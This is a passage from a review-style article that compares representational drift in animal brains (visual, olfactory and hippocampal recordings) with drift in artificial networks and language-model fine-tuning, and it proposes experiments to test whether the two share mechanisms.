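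Measuring how far the weights move is not a reliable substitute for testing old abilities. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that models whose weights have moved comparable distances can differ in how well they generalise. It also found that many methods for stabilising fine-tuning only slow a model's progress along the same curve of declining broad ability. If models are compared after a fixed number of steps, such a method could therefore look protective only because its model has learned less of the new task.

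### Reused features and broken readouts

The evidence that fine-tuning reuses old representations is consistent with the evidence that it breaks fixed readouts, such as probes. A probe takes a weighted sum of many features' activity, using fixed weights. If those features become active more often or more strongly, the probe's score changes even though every feature keeps its direction. This would explain why retraining a probe, or only resetting its threshold, often repaired it.

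Reuse of old features is still easy to overstate. On the tokens where base and chat models differed most, Galichin and colleagues found that the error in their autoencoders' description of the chat model was 0.3 to 0.7 times as large as the difference between the two models, measured in squared distance. Some of this error would exist without fine-tuning, because autoencoders also describe the base model imperfectly, but some may come from changes that the old features miss. Such changes may be concentrated near the output. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, and autoencoders trained on its instruction-tuned version worked almost equally well in the tuned model at every tested layer except the deepest.

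A model can reuse existing features and still lose old abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed some of the model's existing features and suppressed others, while general performance fell severely. Reuse therefore seems to describe much ordinary fine-tuning fairly, but evidence of reuse is not enough to distinguish drift from forgetting. To distinguish them, researchers would have to make the same comparisons on an old task that the model performs equally well before and after fine-tuning. They would also need a control model trained for equally long on the original data, since some change would probably occur even without a new objective.

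## Whether drift in networks looks like drift in brains

The same definition of drift covers animals and artificial networks, but the processes behind it could be quite different. To compare them more closely, researchers need signatures, measurable features of the change that they can compute in both, such as the direction in which activity moves or the number of cells or units that stay active. Researchers have studied at least four signatures, mostly using a different brain area and a different network for each.

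### The direction of drift in visual cortex

Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, analysed public recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice. In the larger data set, 73 mice watched the same 30-second film clip ten times in each of three sessions, at least a day apart. Aitken and colleagues divided the film into one-second blocks and averaged each neuron's activity over each block. This gave each block ten response vectors per session, one for each repeat, with one number per neuron.

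The drift vector of a block is its average response in a later session minus its average response in an earlier one. The ten responses within a session also differ among themselves, and the variational space consists of the few directions in which they differ most. The number of these directions comes from the participation ratio,

D = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, give D = 2.2, which rounds up to three directions. In the mice D averaged 2.7, or about 5 percent of the number of neurons, and the variational space contained 91 percent of the variance.

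About half of the drift, measured by squared length, lay within this small space, compared with only several percent for drift in a random direction. Drift also tended to point opposite to the directions of greatest variance. Neurons that respond strongly also vary more from one repeat to the next, so the most active neurons became less active on average and others became more active in their place.

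Aitken and colleagues trained classifiers in separate sessions to distinguish the first second of the film from the last. Classifiers from different sessions lay at an average angle of 57 degrees to each other, yet a classifier trained in one session was almost as accurate in another. This stable accuracy does not require special coordination among neurons, because rotating a classifier by the same angle in a random direction reduced its accuracy only slightly more.

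A second data set, from mice that had to lick when a picture changed, gave much the same results. The animals' performance did not change significantly, and a classifier given their running speed, pupil size and eye position could not tell the sessions apart.

Part of this pattern would appear in almost any system with stable overall activity. Suppose the average response of two neurons turns by 60 degrees without changing length, from (10, 0) to (5, 8.7). The drift vector is (−5, 8.7), which is as long as the original response and at 120 degrees to it. If total activity stays constant, the neurons that were most active at first will usually become less active. The direction of the effect is therefore weak evidence about its cause, though its strength may be more informative.

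It is also unclear how much of the change was drift in the strict sense. The angle between average responses grew by less than one degree per day over gaps of one to nine days. A classifier could tell the first and third sessions apart with 69 percent accuracy, barely above the 68 percent for neighbouring sessions. Van der Veldt and colleagues class change that does not accumulate as fluctuation rather than drift. Aitken and colleagues reply that slow accumulation is still possible over longer periods. Accumulation is clear in the olfactory cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues found that the strength of neurons' responses to odours on one day explained 52 percent of the variance eight days later, but only 8 percent after 32 days.

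### Six kinds of noise in an image classifier

To find out what could produce the pattern in visual cortex, Aitken and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Once accuracy had settled at 60 to 70 percent, they continued training at a constant learning rate and recorded the 84 units of the last hidden layer ten times per epoch (one pass through the training data). They used a class of images in place of a film block and 1,000 test images in place of its repeats.

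They compared ordinary SGD with five conditions in which they added noise to that layer.

| Noise | What it does | Match with the mice |
|---|---|---|
| SGD alone | Batches differ | Very little drift |
| Additive node noise | Adds a random number to each unit's input | Weak turn away from high-variance directions |
| Additive gradient noise | Adds random numbers to updates of the incoming weights | Weak, and the readout moves more |
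| Multiplicative node noise | Multiplies each unit's activity by a random factor | Strong loss of variance along the top directions, but a poorer match in drift's angle |
| Weight dropout | Removes randomly chosen incoming weights | Good |
| Node dropout | Silences randomly chosen units | Best |

For each kind of added noise, the researchers tried a range of strengths and scored the match on four criteria: the share of drift in the variational space, the turn away from high-variance directions, the loss of variance along those directions, and how classifiers from different times compared. Silencing each unit with a probability of 0.5 gave the best match. With this noise, classifiers from different times lay 71 degrees apart on average but kept 86 percent of their relative accuracy.

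A variant of the experiment suggests why dropout matches so well. When Aitken and colleagues mainly dropped the units whose activity varied most, about 17 at a time instead of 42, the network drifted in a similar way. Dropping the same number of the least variable units caused little drift. Presumably a network that repeatedly has to work without its most active units learns to rely more on others.

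The result counts against theories that attribute drift to batch sampling or random weight changes, since neither reproduced the mouse data well. But the recordings lasted only ten epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001. If drift from sampling noise grows with the cube of the learning rate, as it does in the copying network, ten epochs may have been far too few to detect it.

Even the best match was imperfect. A classifier could tell two moments in the network's training apart without error, while accuracy for telling mouse sessions apart was 68 to 74 percent. For most kinds of noise, the share of drift in the variational space was above chance but smaller than in the mice. The scoring left out the size of drift relative to the average response because that ratio differed between the two mouse data sets.

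Here too, the change hardly accumulated. Its size was nearly constant from a tenth of an epoch onwards. When the researchers redrew the set of units silenced by dropout only once per epoch, the angle between responses changed abruptly at about that interval, which suggests that much of the difference came from the current dropout pattern. But redrawing the pattern without training matched the mouse data much less well, so continued learning must have contributed something.

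### Falling activity in the hippocampus

The simulated networks of Ratzon and colleagues kept losing active units long after they had learned their task. To look for the same trend in animals, the researchers reanalysed recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus that contains many place cells. They compared four data sets from animals that had little or no prior familiarity with their surroundings (Khatib et al., Jercog et al., Karlsson et al. and Sheintuch et al.) with one in which recording began after longer familiarisation (Geva et al.).

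Each slope in the table is the change per minute or per day as a fraction of the first-session value. The cell measure is the fraction of place cells, except in Jercog et al., where it is the number of active cells.

| Recordings | Animals | Earlier familiarity | Period | Slope for cells | Slope for spatial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatib et al. | 8 mice | 3–5 days | 200 minutes | −0.0003 per minute | +0.002 per minute |
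| Jercog et al. | 12 mice | None | 10 days | −0.052 per day | +0.094 per day |
| Karlsson et al. | 9 rats | None | Up to 11 days | −0.048 per day | +0.054 per day |
| Sheintuch et al. | 8 mice | None | 8 days | −0.026 per day | +0.068 per day |
| Geva et al. | 8 mice | 6–9 days | 10 days | Stationary | Stationary |

All eight slopes in the first four rows were large and statistically significant. The slopes for Jercog et al. amount to 47 percent fewer active cells and 85 percent more spatial information per cell from the first day to the tenth. The slopes for Khatib et al. amount to 6 percent fewer place cells and 40 percent more information over 200 minutes.

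The best animal evidence for directed drift is that data from four laboratories, covering two species and two recording methods, all changed in the predicted direction. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* also cites hippocampal studies in which drift over hours accompanied sparser activity.

However, the measures in the animals and the networks are not quite the same. A unit in the networks counts as active if it responds to any input, whereas three of the animal data sets count place cells. A neuron that keeps firing but loses its location preference therefore drops out of the place-cell count. Jercog et al. count active cells, but they recorded with electrodes, which can lose contact with neurons over ten days. The average spatial information per cell can also rise without any cell becoming more selective, if the least selective cells drop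 out.

Getting used to a place changes an animal's behaviour as well as its brain. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, saw activity fall early in their recordings and suspected a link to behaviour, according to Ratzon and colleagues, who themselves think the fall could have been directed drift. The contrast that supports a later, stationary phase depends on a single data set. The animals in Geva et al. and Khatib et al. differed in prior familiarity by only a few days, but sessions lasted 20 minutes in one study and 200 in the other.

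Sparsification is not universal either. Over 32 days in the piriform cortex, the fraction of neurons that responded to an odour and two measures of sparseness changed little, although the responses drifted almost completely. The mice smelled these odours only seven times every eight days, so long familiarity cannot explain the missing trend. The piriform cortex's many recurrent connections might explain it. Ratzon and colleagues note that CA1 has few, and their own networks had none. But the recurrent networks of Poungtubtim and colleagues also became sparser, so this explanation is not entirely convincing.

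### Drift for familiar inputs

Schoonover and colleagues also tested whether experience with an odour slows its drift. Five mice smelled one set of odours every day for 32 days. From day 16, they also smelled a set of unfamiliar odours every eight days. The representations of the daily odours drifted by 0.4 degrees per day, and those of the unfamiliar odours by 0.9. In a second experiment, five mice stopped daily exposure after 16 days and then smelled both sets every eight days. The representations of both sets then drifted by 1.0 degree per day. Daily exposure evidently slows drift only while it continues.

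Differences in sniffing can affect comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar odours. In *Experience shapes the transformation of olfactory representations along the cortico-hippocampal pathway*, mice breathed faster when they met a new odour, though the difference disappeared after three presentations. Faster sniffing probably does not explain the result of Schoonover and colleagues, because in their second experiment the representations of formerly familiar odours drifted as fast as those of unfamiliar ones.

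The theory of the copying network predicts this pattern, but the close numerical match is a coincidence. In that network, a stimulus that makes up half of all inputs drifts at 46 percent of the others' rate, while the ratio in mice is 0.4 to 0.9, or 44 percent. The theoretical rate refers to squared angles, however, so typical angles would differ by a factor of √0.46, or 0.68. Nobody knows, either, what share of a mouse's relevant inputs a daily odour makes up.

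The qualitative agreement is also weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the olfactory recordings were public by 2020. *A Model for Representational Drift* (Pashakhanloo, 2022) used them to motivate a model of drift the year before the theory of the copying network appeared.

In OpenCoder, Wilam found no tendency for the carriers of common constructs to change more slowly. This counts against a simple law that frequent exposure slows drift in all networks, but it isn't an exact counterpart of the mouse experiment. Schoonover and colleagues changed how often an animal met an odour, whereas Wilam compared constructs that also differ in grammar, meaning and surrounding code. A closer counterpart would make a random half of inputs of the same kind more frequent for part of the training, then return them to their old frequency. If the network behaves like the olfactory cortex,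 the drift for those inputs should slow and then speed up again.

The effect may not hold throughout the brain either. Aitken and colleagues compared mice that saw the pictures they had trained on with mice that saw new ones. Drift was larger for new pictures, but the average response was larger too, and the ratio of drift to response was similar. The kind of stimulus seems to matter more in visual cortex than in olfactory cortex. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* cites recordings from visual cortex in which responses to moving gratings were stable for weeks while the encoding of natural films changed considerably. In olfactory cortex, drift depended little on an odour's chemistry.

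### Stable structure under changing neurons

In some animal recordings, as in several small networks, single units change while the similarities between inputs stay stable. The olfactory cortex is the main exception. For each recording day, Schoonover and colleagues calculated how strongly the responses to each pair of odours correlated. These correlations differed more between days that were further apart, and the difference approached the level they got by shuffling the odour labels.

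Schoonover and colleagues had chosen chemically diverse odours, which may be important. *Representational maps in the brain* describes recordings in which the piriform cortex systematically represented the chemical relationships among a large set of odours. According to Schoonover and colleagues, this structure is similar across animals for very similar odours but not apparent for dissimilar ones. Drift may preserve similarities that come from the inputs and scramble those that arise by chance from one animal's wiring. Recording responses to a set of similar odours for a month would test this.

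Preserved structure does not distinguish brains from networks, because networks vary as much as brain areas do in how well they preserve it. In the image classifiers that Si and Qin trained with replay, the similarities between images were far more stable than the activity patterns. In OpenCoder, the overlap between carrier sets changed for most pairs of constructs.

Aitken and colleagues measured coordination more directly, using the angle between the drift vectors for two groups of responses. The angle would be 0 degrees if both groups moved in the same direction and about 90 degrees if their movements were unrelated. In the mice, the drift vectors for trials on which the animal detected a change and trials on which it missed one were 57 to 69 degrees apart on average. In the network with node dropout, the drift vectors for two classes of images were 40 degrees apart. The two groups' drift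 was therefore partly aligned in both systems, and more closely aligned in the network.

Differences in method can easily look like differences between brain areas. A classifier trained on earlier recordings stopped working in the olfactory cortex but kept working in the visual cortex. Aitken and colleagues point out, however, that the olfactory classifier had to choose among more options using fewer neurons. It was also tested over 32 days, compared with at most nine for the visual one.

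### How much a shared signature proves

A match between an animal and a network supports a mechanism only if other mechanisms would have produced something different. Drift first drew attention because decoders failed while behaviour stayed stable. That result is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because Braun and colleagues obtained it from a random walk among optimal solutions, without modelling a learning process.

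The other signatures are more useful, but each has several possible causes.

| Signature | What can produce it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The most active cells lose activity | Any turnover with constant total activity, and dropout most strongly | Weak additive noise as the only source, if the effect is strong |
| Fewer active cells, then a plateau | A push towards flatness, a walk in which most solutions are sparse, or changing behaviour in animals | A walk among solutions that are all equally sparse |
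| Slower drift for frequent inputs | Sampling noise, or new memories overwriting old ones that exposure refreshes | Noise that moves all representations equally |
| Stable similarities between inputs | A shared rotation, whatever drives it | Independent drift of single cells |

Even the third row may overstate the evidence for sampling noise. In the Hebbian networks of Qin and colleagues, synaptic noise rotates the low-variance directions fastest. Presenting a stimulus more often would increase the variance along its direction, so synaptic noise could also make its representation drift more slowly. Those networks do not match every brain area, though. Aitken and colleagues note that the networks' neurons drift least when they respond most strongly, nearly the opposite of the pattern in the mice's visual cortex.

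Comparing several features of drift in the same tissue reveals more than comparing any one alone. Responses in the olfactory cortex drift more slowly for familiar odours and do not become sparser, and the copying network accounts for both. These recordings are the best support for the theory's account of how frequency affects drift. But drift in the copying network is a rigid rotation, which would preserve the similarities between responses to different odours, and in the recordings those similarities changed. A nonlinear version might explain both the frequency effect and the changing similarities, but the linear one cannot be the whole explanation.

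Some explanations of drift would not require noisy learning in the cortex. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a detailed simulation to explore whether new inhibitory neurons in the olfactory bulb, one step before the piriform cortex, could cause gradual changes in odour responses. Ordinary artificial networks have no comparable source of new neurons. In the recordings reported in *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, responses in the bulb stayed relatively stable for months, so the changes would have to be small there and grow on the way to the cortex.

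The best way to separate these mechanisms is to intervene and measure how drift responds. For example, Pashakhanloo proposed a test with distractor odours to tell sampling noise from synaptic noise. He suggests that irrelevant input might also explain why drift differs between films and gratings, since complex stimuli contain more of it, but he calls the connection speculative. Films and gratings also differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of irrelevant input. The distractor test avoids this problem, and researchers could run it on a network.

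## Whether networks and brains drift for the same reasons and cope in the same way

An artificial network's weights change only when a training algorithm updates them, so a language model deployed with fixed weights cannot drift, however many prompts it processes. The same input in the same context will produce the same hidden activity a year later, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A different conversation before the input changes the activity, but only while that conversation lasts, so the change is fluctuation rather than drift.

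A brain has no such fixed state. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, synapses turn over constantly, even without a learning signal. They consider turnover one cause of drift but not the only one, because turnover alone would gradually return learned connections to their initial state, and the animal would forget.

Weight decay is an ordinary network's nearest equivalent to turnover in a brain, since it shrinks every weight regardless of the data. In the copying network with a learning rate of 0.005 and weight decay of 0.04, it multiplies every weight by 0.9998 at each step. If the network stopped learning from examples but the decay continued, the weights in both layers would halve in about 3,500 steps, and the output would fall to a quarter of its size. Training prevents this because every step also includes an example to copy. A brain would need something similar to offset turnover,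 even during weeks without practice.

Evidence that turnover causes drift is mostly indirect. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that turnover and learning-related plasticity both decline with age, and cite recordings in which drift declines too, but either or both could explain the decline in drift. De Snoo, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Exercise accelerates place cell representational drift*, tested whether changes in the physical connections between neurons contribute to drift. They found that exercise sped up drift, which fits that idea, but exercise affects much more than connections.

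Drift might not require synapses to change. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Haimerl and Machens in which long-lasting changes in excitability, or how readily a neuron fires, produced drift without synaptic plasticity. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* combines excitability changes and synaptic plasticity in one model. When a memory reactivates its group of neurons, other neurons that are excitable at that moment also fire and join the group. The closest counterpart in an artificial network is a unit's bias, a number added to its input, but biases, like weights, change only during training.

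### Elapsed time and experience

If drift came only from learning a task, it should stop when the animal stops doing the task. Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2022), in *Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus*, recorded from CA1 while mice ran on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. The longer the mice spent on a track, the more its representation drifted, regardless of the total time that had passed. The title of the published version limits the claim to drift within a day.

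Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) studied longer periods in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, with mice exploring two familiar environments over several weeks. The mice visited one environment every two days and the other every four, according to an earlier conference abstract by Geva (2022), *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift*. Two recordings made four days apart therefore had another visit between them in the first environment but not in the second. Elapsed time mostly changed how active the neurons were, while experience mostly changed where in the environment they responded. The changes in activity were common to both environments, but the changes in spatial tuning were specific to each.

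The changes in tuning are consistent with learning. Van der Veldt and colleagues say repeated visits to an environment are like further passes through the training data after performance has levelled off. Each visit would update the synapses involved in that environment, but time away would not.

The changes in activity occurred in both environments, so they are harder to explain as continued learning of either one. A shift in excitability is a more natural explanation, because it would affect a neuron in every environment. But a mouse keeps storing other memories in the same hippocampus between visits. Devalle and colleagues fitted their model of ongoing memory storage to long-term recordings from the mouse hippocampus, so other learning remains a possible cause.

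A more direct test went against that explanation. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, placed mice in a new environment for an hour after each visit to a familiar track. They expected the new memories to disturb the old representation, but drift on the familiar track slowed. They suggest that each memory occupies its own region of the space of possible activity patterns, and that neighboring regions limit where it can drift. Alternatively, the extra hour may have affected replay, in which the hippocampus repeats earlier activity during rest or sleep. Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, cite a study in which replay predicted how stable spatial representations would be.

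The relative effects of time and experience on drift also differ between brain areas. In mouse prefrontal cortex, *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared recordings seven days apart, with either daily practice or no exposure to the task between them. The neurons' tuning changed equally in both cases, so the slow drift seems to depend on elapsed time. Such drift is difficult to reproduce in a network whose weights change only while it trains.

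### Behaviour that can pass for drift

Some reported drift may not involve any lasting change in the brain. Suppose a film produces the response (5, 1) in two of a mouse's neurons, and running adds (0, 4). When the mouse runs, the combined response is (5, 5), which is 34 degrees from the response at rest, although the neurons' response to the film itself is the same.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, found evidence that changes in behaviour contribute to drift. They analysed public mouse recordings that other researchers had used to document drift. The mice watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Neural responses changed most between blocks in the mice whose pupil size changed most, a sign of changing arousal. Responses remained fairly stable in mice whose behaviour changed little, so time alone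 had only a small effect.

The same measure showed apparent drift in CA1, where the neurons had no reliable response to the film. Their average activity was similar within a block and changed between blocks along with the animal's behaviour. A drop in the similarity of activity can therefore look like representation drift even where neurons barely represent the film.

Pupil size and running increased between blocks of films, but not significantly between blocks of moving gratings. This might partly explain why responses to films seem less stable than responses to gratings, without assuming that the brain learns the two differently. The recordings lasted only hours, so they do not show that behaviour explains changes over weeks.

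Bats provide stronger evidence that behaviour matters over longer periods. *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats* (2022) reports that most CA1 neurons stayed active and kept their spatial preferences for days and weeks as the bats repeated very similar flights. Apparent changes in the neurons' activity were largely due to differences in the flights. Turning the lights on or off changed how the bats flew and made the neurons look unstable, but the neurons' responses were stable when the researchers compared similar flight paths.

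A similar explanation does not work for CA1 in mice. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to control what mice sensed. Differences in the surroundings or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. According to a passage of the paper quoted by the science news site IFLScience, only 164 of 391 place cells kept the same place fields from the first day to the fifth. Daniel Dombeck, one of the researchers, told the site he had expected the controlled environment to make the memories more stable.

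In that study, a place cell's excitability predicted its later drift better than anything else the team examined, and more excitable cells drifted less. This does not necessarily contradict the model in which excitable neurons join a memory. Neurons could join when their excitability rises and stay in the memory if it remains high.

In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, mice ran a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic device that recorded their position, speed, acceleration and applied force. The correlation between population responses decayed with a time constant of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days. Removing the changes associated with behaviour lengthened the time constant to 11.4 sessions, making drift about a sixth slower. The behavioural measurements did not include pupil size, so arousal could account for some of the remaining drift.

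No correction for behaviour can be complete. Lee and Brandon point out that an active animal's behaviour always varies, so experience and behavioural variation are hard to separate even with careful controls. Still, the virtual-reality experiment makes it unlikely that behaviour accounts for most of the drift in the mouse hippocampus.

### Regions that change little

Neurons in some brain areas keep the same responses for weeks. *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* found that groups of neurons in the visual cortex remained stable across weeks, both with and without visual stimulation. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* found that the relationship between movement and the firing of individual neurons in the rat motor cortex and striatum was stable over at least 20 days within one kind of behaviour, such as eating or exploring, but differed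 greatly between behaviours.

The figure-8 maze recordings seem to conflict with this, since motor cortex drifted there about as fast as visual cortex. But that study measured how neurons responded to positions in the maze, not how their activity related to movement. A motor neuron could keep a stable relationship with a movement while becoming more or less active at a particular place. This possibility does not settle the matter, and *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* describes the stability of single neurons as an open dispute. It cites a recent study that found them stable and attributed most fluctuations to unrestricted movement.

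In songbirds, drift can vary within one brain area. Zebra finches sing a single learned song with little variation, and precisely timed neurons in a forebrain area called HVC drive the song. According to the studies that van der Veldt and colleagues review, these neurons drift little while the bird performs the song in its fixed form, but can drift more when it practises alone or after it sleeps.

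Task demands may also affect drift in the hippocampus. The review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes recordings in which place cells were far more stable when mice had to use spatial cues than when they had no reason to attend to them. Solution-manifold theories would predict this difference if a demanding task leaves fewer equally good ways to represent a place. However, attention could also make the animal's behaviour more consistent, so the result does not establish that the solution manifold is the explanation.

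Van der Veldt and colleagues propose that drift accumulates from area to area, so that it is lowest near the senses and the muscles and highest in the hippocampus, which is many connections away from both. In artificial networks, the loss assigns a fixed meaning to each output unit, so the unit's response cannot change freely even if the hidden layers drift. Muscles may constrain motor neurons in a similar way, which could explain the low drift near the muscles. But the four cortical areas in the figure-8 maze drifted on nearly the same timescale, with time constants of 9.1 to 9.9 sessions, so the proposed gradient does not appear everywhere.

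### How a readout could follow its inputs

When a representation moves in directions that affect behaviour, its readout has to adjust. Backpropagation, which calculates the weight updates, adjusts the layers together. In the two-layer linear network, with the same symbols as before, e is the desired output minus the actual output. Apart from weight decay, one step changes the readout weights W by ηehᵀ and the input weights U by ηWᵀexᵀ.

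The change in a readout weight depends only on the activity arriving at that connection and the error at the unit it reaches, and a biological synapse could plausibly use both. The change in U also depends on the readout weights W, and a synapse has no obvious access to the strengths of connections further on. A brain area might therefore track a drifting input with the same learning rule as a network's last layer, but it would need a source for the error.

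Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested whether such a rule would be enough. They reanalysed the recordings from parietal cortex in which Driscoll and colleagues had found reorganisation over weeks. Drift was more constrained than chance would predict, but a fixed linear readout still deteriorated. The researchers estimated that modest changes in synaptic strength could compensate, and a readout updated by a local rule that used its error decoded the animal's behaviour over many days. The drift was recorded from real neurons, but the readout was a computer model, and the researchers supplied the correct answers needed to calculate its error.

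Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, removed the need for an external error signal. Their simulated readout neuron strengthens connections from inputs that are active when it is active, and homeostatic processes keep its overall activity within a normal range. Because many input neurons carry overlapping information, if a few change, the others still activate the readout at the right time, and it can learn the changed neurons' new responses. Connections among readout neurons also help, because neurons that still respond correctly can correct one that has begun to respond incorrectly.

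The earlier layer with two units and four inputs shows why such a readout needs drift to be gradual. Its hidden vectors were A = (3, 1), B = (3, −1), C = (−3, 1) and D = (−3, −1), with A and B in a category that the readout identified from unit 1. After the vectors rotate by 30 degrees, the old readout still classifies every input correctly. If the readout is then refitted to point from the average non-member to the average member, using its own classifications as labels, it also turns by 30 degrees. After two more rounds of rotation and refitting, the layer and the readout have both turned by 90 degrees without a classification error.

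If the layer turns by 90 degrees in a single step, the old readout classifies B and D as members. The average of B and D is then (1, 0), and the average of A and C is (−1, 0), so the same procedure leaves the readout unchanged, and its errors will persist without outside information. This procedure is a simplification, not the one Rule and O'Leary simulated, but any readout trained on its own classifications runs this risk.

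*Drifting assemblies for persistent memory* (Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a memory to survive even if all its neurons are replaced. In the model, a memory is an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that tend to fire together. Noisy activity and spontaneous synaptic turnover gradually move neurons from one assembly to another. When a neuron fires with its new assembly, it also strengthens its connections with that assembly's inputs and outputs, while homeostatic plasticity keeps the connections from growing without limit. The assembly can therefore keep its role after losing every original member.

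This proposal applies to memories that an animal does not practise, because spontaneous reactivation can maintain the connections. Kalle Kossio and colleagues showed in simulations that this mechanism works and argued that it can explain experiments in which the neurons involved in a fear memory changed over time. Neither their study nor Rule and O'Leary's observed synapses tracking a drifting input in a living brain.

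Artificial networks can compensate for drift in ways comparable to the brain's. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that replaying old examples lets later layers track changes in earlier ones. Duan's realignment of old probes also worked without labels, but it used an explicit mathematical fit rather than a rule a synapse could apply. A fixed probe resembles a readout area whose plasticity has stopped while its inputs continue to drift.

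Some drift may require little compensation. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, a fixed readout for context remained usable despite the drift. The recordings from the figure-8 maze are less informative about readouts. When one area drifted more or less than expected in a session, other areas tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.66. But this correlation compares only the amount of drift in each area, so it doesn't show whether connections between the areas adjusted to it.

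The coordination could also have causes outside the brain. One microscope recorded all four areas, so a session with poorer image quality might make all of them look less stable. The reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, which could have changed activity in several areas at once. The controls for behaviour might not remove these effects.

### Conditions that make comparison difficult

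Researchers usually measure drift in training steps for networks and in days for animals, and neither unit converts directly into the other. The results of Geva and colleagues suggest that biological drift depends on at least two quantities, experience and elapsed time. For changes in spatial tuning, the number of visits or laps may be the better counterpart to training steps. Elapsed time is more appropriate for changes in activity rates, but it has no equivalent in ordinary training.

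Networks and brains also differ in how their learning rates change. Developers often lower a network's learning rate towards zero near the end of training, whereas plasticity in animals declines with age but continues. A network trained at a constant rate is therefore a better comparison for an adult mouse recorded over a month.

A network also typically trains on a fixed collection of examples, while an animal lives in a world that keeps changing. Lee and Brandon say they know of no experiment that systematically compared drift in constant and variable surroundings. Variation might increase drift by producing more varied behaviour, or reduce it by making the animal distinguish similar situations more carefully. Researchers could use a network to help separate these possibilities, because they can vary its inputs without changing anything else.

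The largest practical difference may be how much researchers can observe. In an artificial network, they can read every unit at every checkpoint. In the figure-8 maze study, they recorded over 110,000 neurons in six mice but could match only about half of the cells between any two sessions. They could follow about 100/N percent of the cells through N sessions, or 7 percent through all 14. A neuron that disappears from such a recording may have fallen silent, or the method may have failed to detect it.

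Partial sampling can also make information seem to disappear. In the two-unit copying network, someone who recorded only unit 1 could read the first input number before the 90-degree rotation but not afterwards, even though the full layer would still contain it. Before comparing a network with a mouse brain, researchers should therefore hide most of the network's units, drop some from each session and add realistic measurement noise. Otherwise, differences in the recordings could look like differences in drift.

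### Experiments that would show a shared mechanism

If brains and networks drift for the same reason, they should respond alike when researchers change the supposed cause. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) showed in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift* that such interventions are possible in animals. Inhibiting granule cells in the dentate gyrus, an area upstream of CA1, markedly reduced drift in CA1 while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. Drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes and did not build up steadily during each one.

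This is evidence against noise within CA1 as a complete explanation. It doesn't show whether the granule cells change CA1's synapses or send it different inputs on different occasions. Blocking plasticity in CA1 while leaving its inputs intact would help distinguish these possibilities. The equivalent in an artificial network is to freeze a later layer while earlier ones keep training. Any remaining drift in the frozen layer's representations must come from its inputs.

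Researchers could also repeat the experiment by Elyasaf and colleagues in artificial networks. After each round of training on an old task, one group of networks would train on a new task and a control group would not. The new task could slow drift by limiting the networks to solutions that work for both tasks, or speed it up by disturbing shared weights. Researchers could then vary how many units the two tasks share in networks, and how similar the new environments are to the familiar one in mice. If limits on the available solutions explain the slowing in both systems, more overlap between the tasks or environments should slow drift more in both.

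A more precise test is to measure how drift depends on plasticity. The theories for small networks differ in how they predict halving the learning rate will affect the growth in squared angle per update.

| Main source of drift | Expected rate after halving the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise that must first push the weights off the solution manifold | One eighth |
| Sampling noise that pushes directly along the manifold | One quarter |
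| Synaptic noise whose variance is proportional to the learning rate | One half |
| Turnover that is independent of learning | Little or no change |

Researchers could first check these predictions in a network, recording only a small sample of its units. They could then partly reduce plasticity in a mouse brain area and compare drift after the same number of visits. They would need to test several levels of plasticity, because a mixture of sources could match any one row at a single level. They would also need to measure the change in plasticity directly, because a drug that weakens it might also alter arousal, behaviour or excitability.
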